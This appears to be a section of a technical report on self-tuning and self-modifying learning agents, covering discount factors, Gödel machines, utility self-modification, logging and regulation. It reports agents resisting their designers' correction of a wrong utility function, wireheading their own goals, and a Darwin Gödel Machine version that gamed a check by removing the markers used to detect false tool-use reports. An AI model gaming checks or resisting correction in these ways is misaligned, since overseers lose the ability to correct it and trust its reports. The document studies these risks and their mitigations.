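### When a setting changes what the agent pursues

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 3. Waiting is worth 3γ¹⁰, which is more than 1 only if

γ > (1/3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.90.

If the tuning layer lowers γ from 0.95 to 0.85, the value of waiting falls from 1.80 to 0.59, and the agent reverses its choice even though the rewards are the same. With an inverse temperature of 10, its chance of waiting drops from over 99.9% to 1.6%.

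Xu and colleagues describe a discount factor near 1 as a long-sighted goal and one near 0 as a short-sighted goal, so in their terms an agent that tunes its discount factor, γ, changes its goal. Their agent also has a fixed outer discount factor, γ′, and they say that the outer settings should ideally be a good proxy for the agent's true objective. If they are, γ is only a means to that objective. A low γ can serve a long-sighted objective because many algorithms learn faster with it. They cite earlier work suggesting that an agent may do best if it starts with a short horizon and extends it once learning has begun to succeed.

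The answer depends on whether the outer objective can correct γ in practice. At γ′ = 0.99, waiting is worth 2.71, so a meta-level that receives the results of both choices should raise γ again. But at γ = 0.85 the agent waits only about once in 61 choices, so evidence for waiting accumulates slowly. If the meta-level adds up rewards over only five steps, it never credits the larger reward to the decision to wait. The agent could then keep taking the small reward indefinitely, in effect pursuing a short-sighted goal whatever γ′ its designers had chosen.

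Taking the small reward can also be the right choice. If the larger reward has a 10% risk of disappearing at each step, it has only a 35% chance of lasting ten steps. Even at γ′ = 0.99, waiting is worth 0.95, which is less than the immediate reward of 1. An agent that had learned this risk accurately would also take the small reward at γ = 0.95. Lowering γ helps only if the agent's value estimates don't account for the risk.

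Novelty and entropy weights also affect what an agent pursues, because they change the quantity it tries to maximise. A learning rate is more clearly a means, since it only affects how the agent learns to maximise that quantity.

The outer objective also only approximates what designers want. Atari players want a high total score, but an outer discount factor of γ′ = 0.995 gives much less weight to points more than a few hundred steps away. Designers still choose this factor, and Xu and colleagues note that it could even set a longer horizon than the original problem's, perhaps spanning many episodes.

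### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, so it has no permanently fixed top layer. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Makmal and colleagues say it contains every possible level of learning and is mainly of theoretical interest because it is so complex. Its designers still provide the first utility function and the assumptions its proofs start from.

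In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a practical variant of the Gödel machine that relies on tests instead of proofs. A coding agent edits its own program, and the system saves the versions that work in an archive and develops new ones from them. The agent's success rate on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent, the benchmark and the procedure for choosing which versions to develop all stayed the same.

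An agent with this much freedom might be able to rewrite its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when it would want to. They consider a chess program that discovers a command for changing its own utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1. The program could replace it with a function that always returns 1. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

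- A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have then. With a discount factor of 0.9, the change promises the maximum total of 10, so the agent makes it and no longer cares about chess.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but does not foresee that a modification will change its behaviour. Since all modifications look equally good, it may damage itself by accident.
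- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and predicts how its modified self will act. If honest play is worth 0.5 and its modified self would earn only 0.1 by the current standard, it leaves its goal alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. The proof doesn't require a penalty for self-modification, but it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also doesn't rule out other ways of cheating, such as tampering with a chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

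An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) shows that a rational agent will not choose to change either its utility function or its discounting. This is compatible with agents that lower their own γ, because the discount factor in Hibbard's proof is the one the agent uses to judge everything, including its own modifications. In a meta-gradient agent, that discount factor is γ′. A meta-level without a separate γ′ would behave like the hedonistic agent.

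### Why tuning a few numbers is a weaker power

Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification. Q-learning, for example, changes its preferred action in each state as it learns, but one fixed rule still determines its next action from its whole history. The same reasoning applies to most self-tuning agents, because the base level and the tuning layer together form one fixed program in which only the numbers change.

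The range of possible changes is also much smaller than the range of programs an agent might write, which nobody could test in full. Ten values for k and two rules for d give 20 combinations, which an engineer could test one by one. A tuning layer also has no model of its designers and cannot add new abilities to the agent, so it cannot plan against the designers.

Even a few badly chosen settings can do a lot of damage. With d = 1, a projective-simulation agent forgets everything it has learned at every step, and a learning rate that is far too high can ruin a neural network. A small range of options makes the consequences easier to check but doesn't remove the need to check them.

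### Correcting and recording the changes

Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrong utility function, because a corrected agent would do worse by the original function. It may also remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers the utility it expects.

A simple tuning layer can undo a correction automatically, though it cannot plan such resistance. If an engineer doubles the temperature of a soft actor-critic agent by hand, the policy becomes more random than its entropy target, so the tuning rule gradually lowers the temperature again. To make a lasting change, the engineer has to alter the target or switch off the rule.

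Explicit settings are easy to record. STAC tunes six, so a complete log of them needs only six numbers per update, whereas its network has too many weights for anyone to read. Recurrent learners are harder to monitor because they can change how fast they learn without any setting that an engineer could log. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and its definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment.

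Logs are useful only if the agent cannot tamper with them. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its coding agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports. An agent that can change only γ and an entropy weight cannot remove such markers.

### Limits and freezing

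Regulators already allow some systems to change within limits agreed in advance. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified in the original one. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve planned changes to a medical device that uses AI in advance if the manufacturer describes them, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks.

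A permitted range for each setting would fit well into such a plan, but behaviour can still differ within a narrow range. The agent in the earlier example reverses its choice at a value of γ between 0.85 and 0.95. Separate limits can also allow dangerous combinations, such as thousands of small learning rates that together make an update far too large.

Freezing the settings prevents further drift and makes earlier tests more informative about later behaviour. The agent can still change, because the base level can keep learning under the frozen settings. Freezing too early can also make a temporary preference for quick rewards permanent, for example if the tuning layer has lowered γ to 0.85 only to speed up early learning.

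### Whether adaptation makes agents safer

Fixed settings can be dangerous when conditions change. A robot might keep walking as before after a floor became slippery, much as the agent without damping learned only one of the attacker's two rules. Makmal and colleagues compare people, who adapt well but are rarely optimal, with machines that can master one task and fail completely at another. They expect flexible agents to be somewhat slower and perhaps less successful, which may be acceptable where a failure would do serious harm.

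Many self-tuning agents explore or forget more when they run into trouble, which can make the problem worse. Under Khamassi and Tzafestas's rule, a robot moves more randomly when its reward drops. If a faulty sensor caused the drop, the robot becomes less predictable while it is also less able to sense what it is doing.

Forgetting carries a different risk, because damping also weakens links that still work. An agent that raised d after an unrelated setback could forget how to avoid a hazard it rarely meets. Doya suggested that many emotional and mental disorders in people similarly result from learning systems that run out of control.

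The experiments with self-tuning agents measured rewards and scores rather than accidents, so they do not show whether adaptation prevents more harm than it causes. Designers can reduce the risks by limiting how much an agent explores near people and by keeping essential safety responses, such as an emergency stop, outside the part of the agent that learns and forgets.
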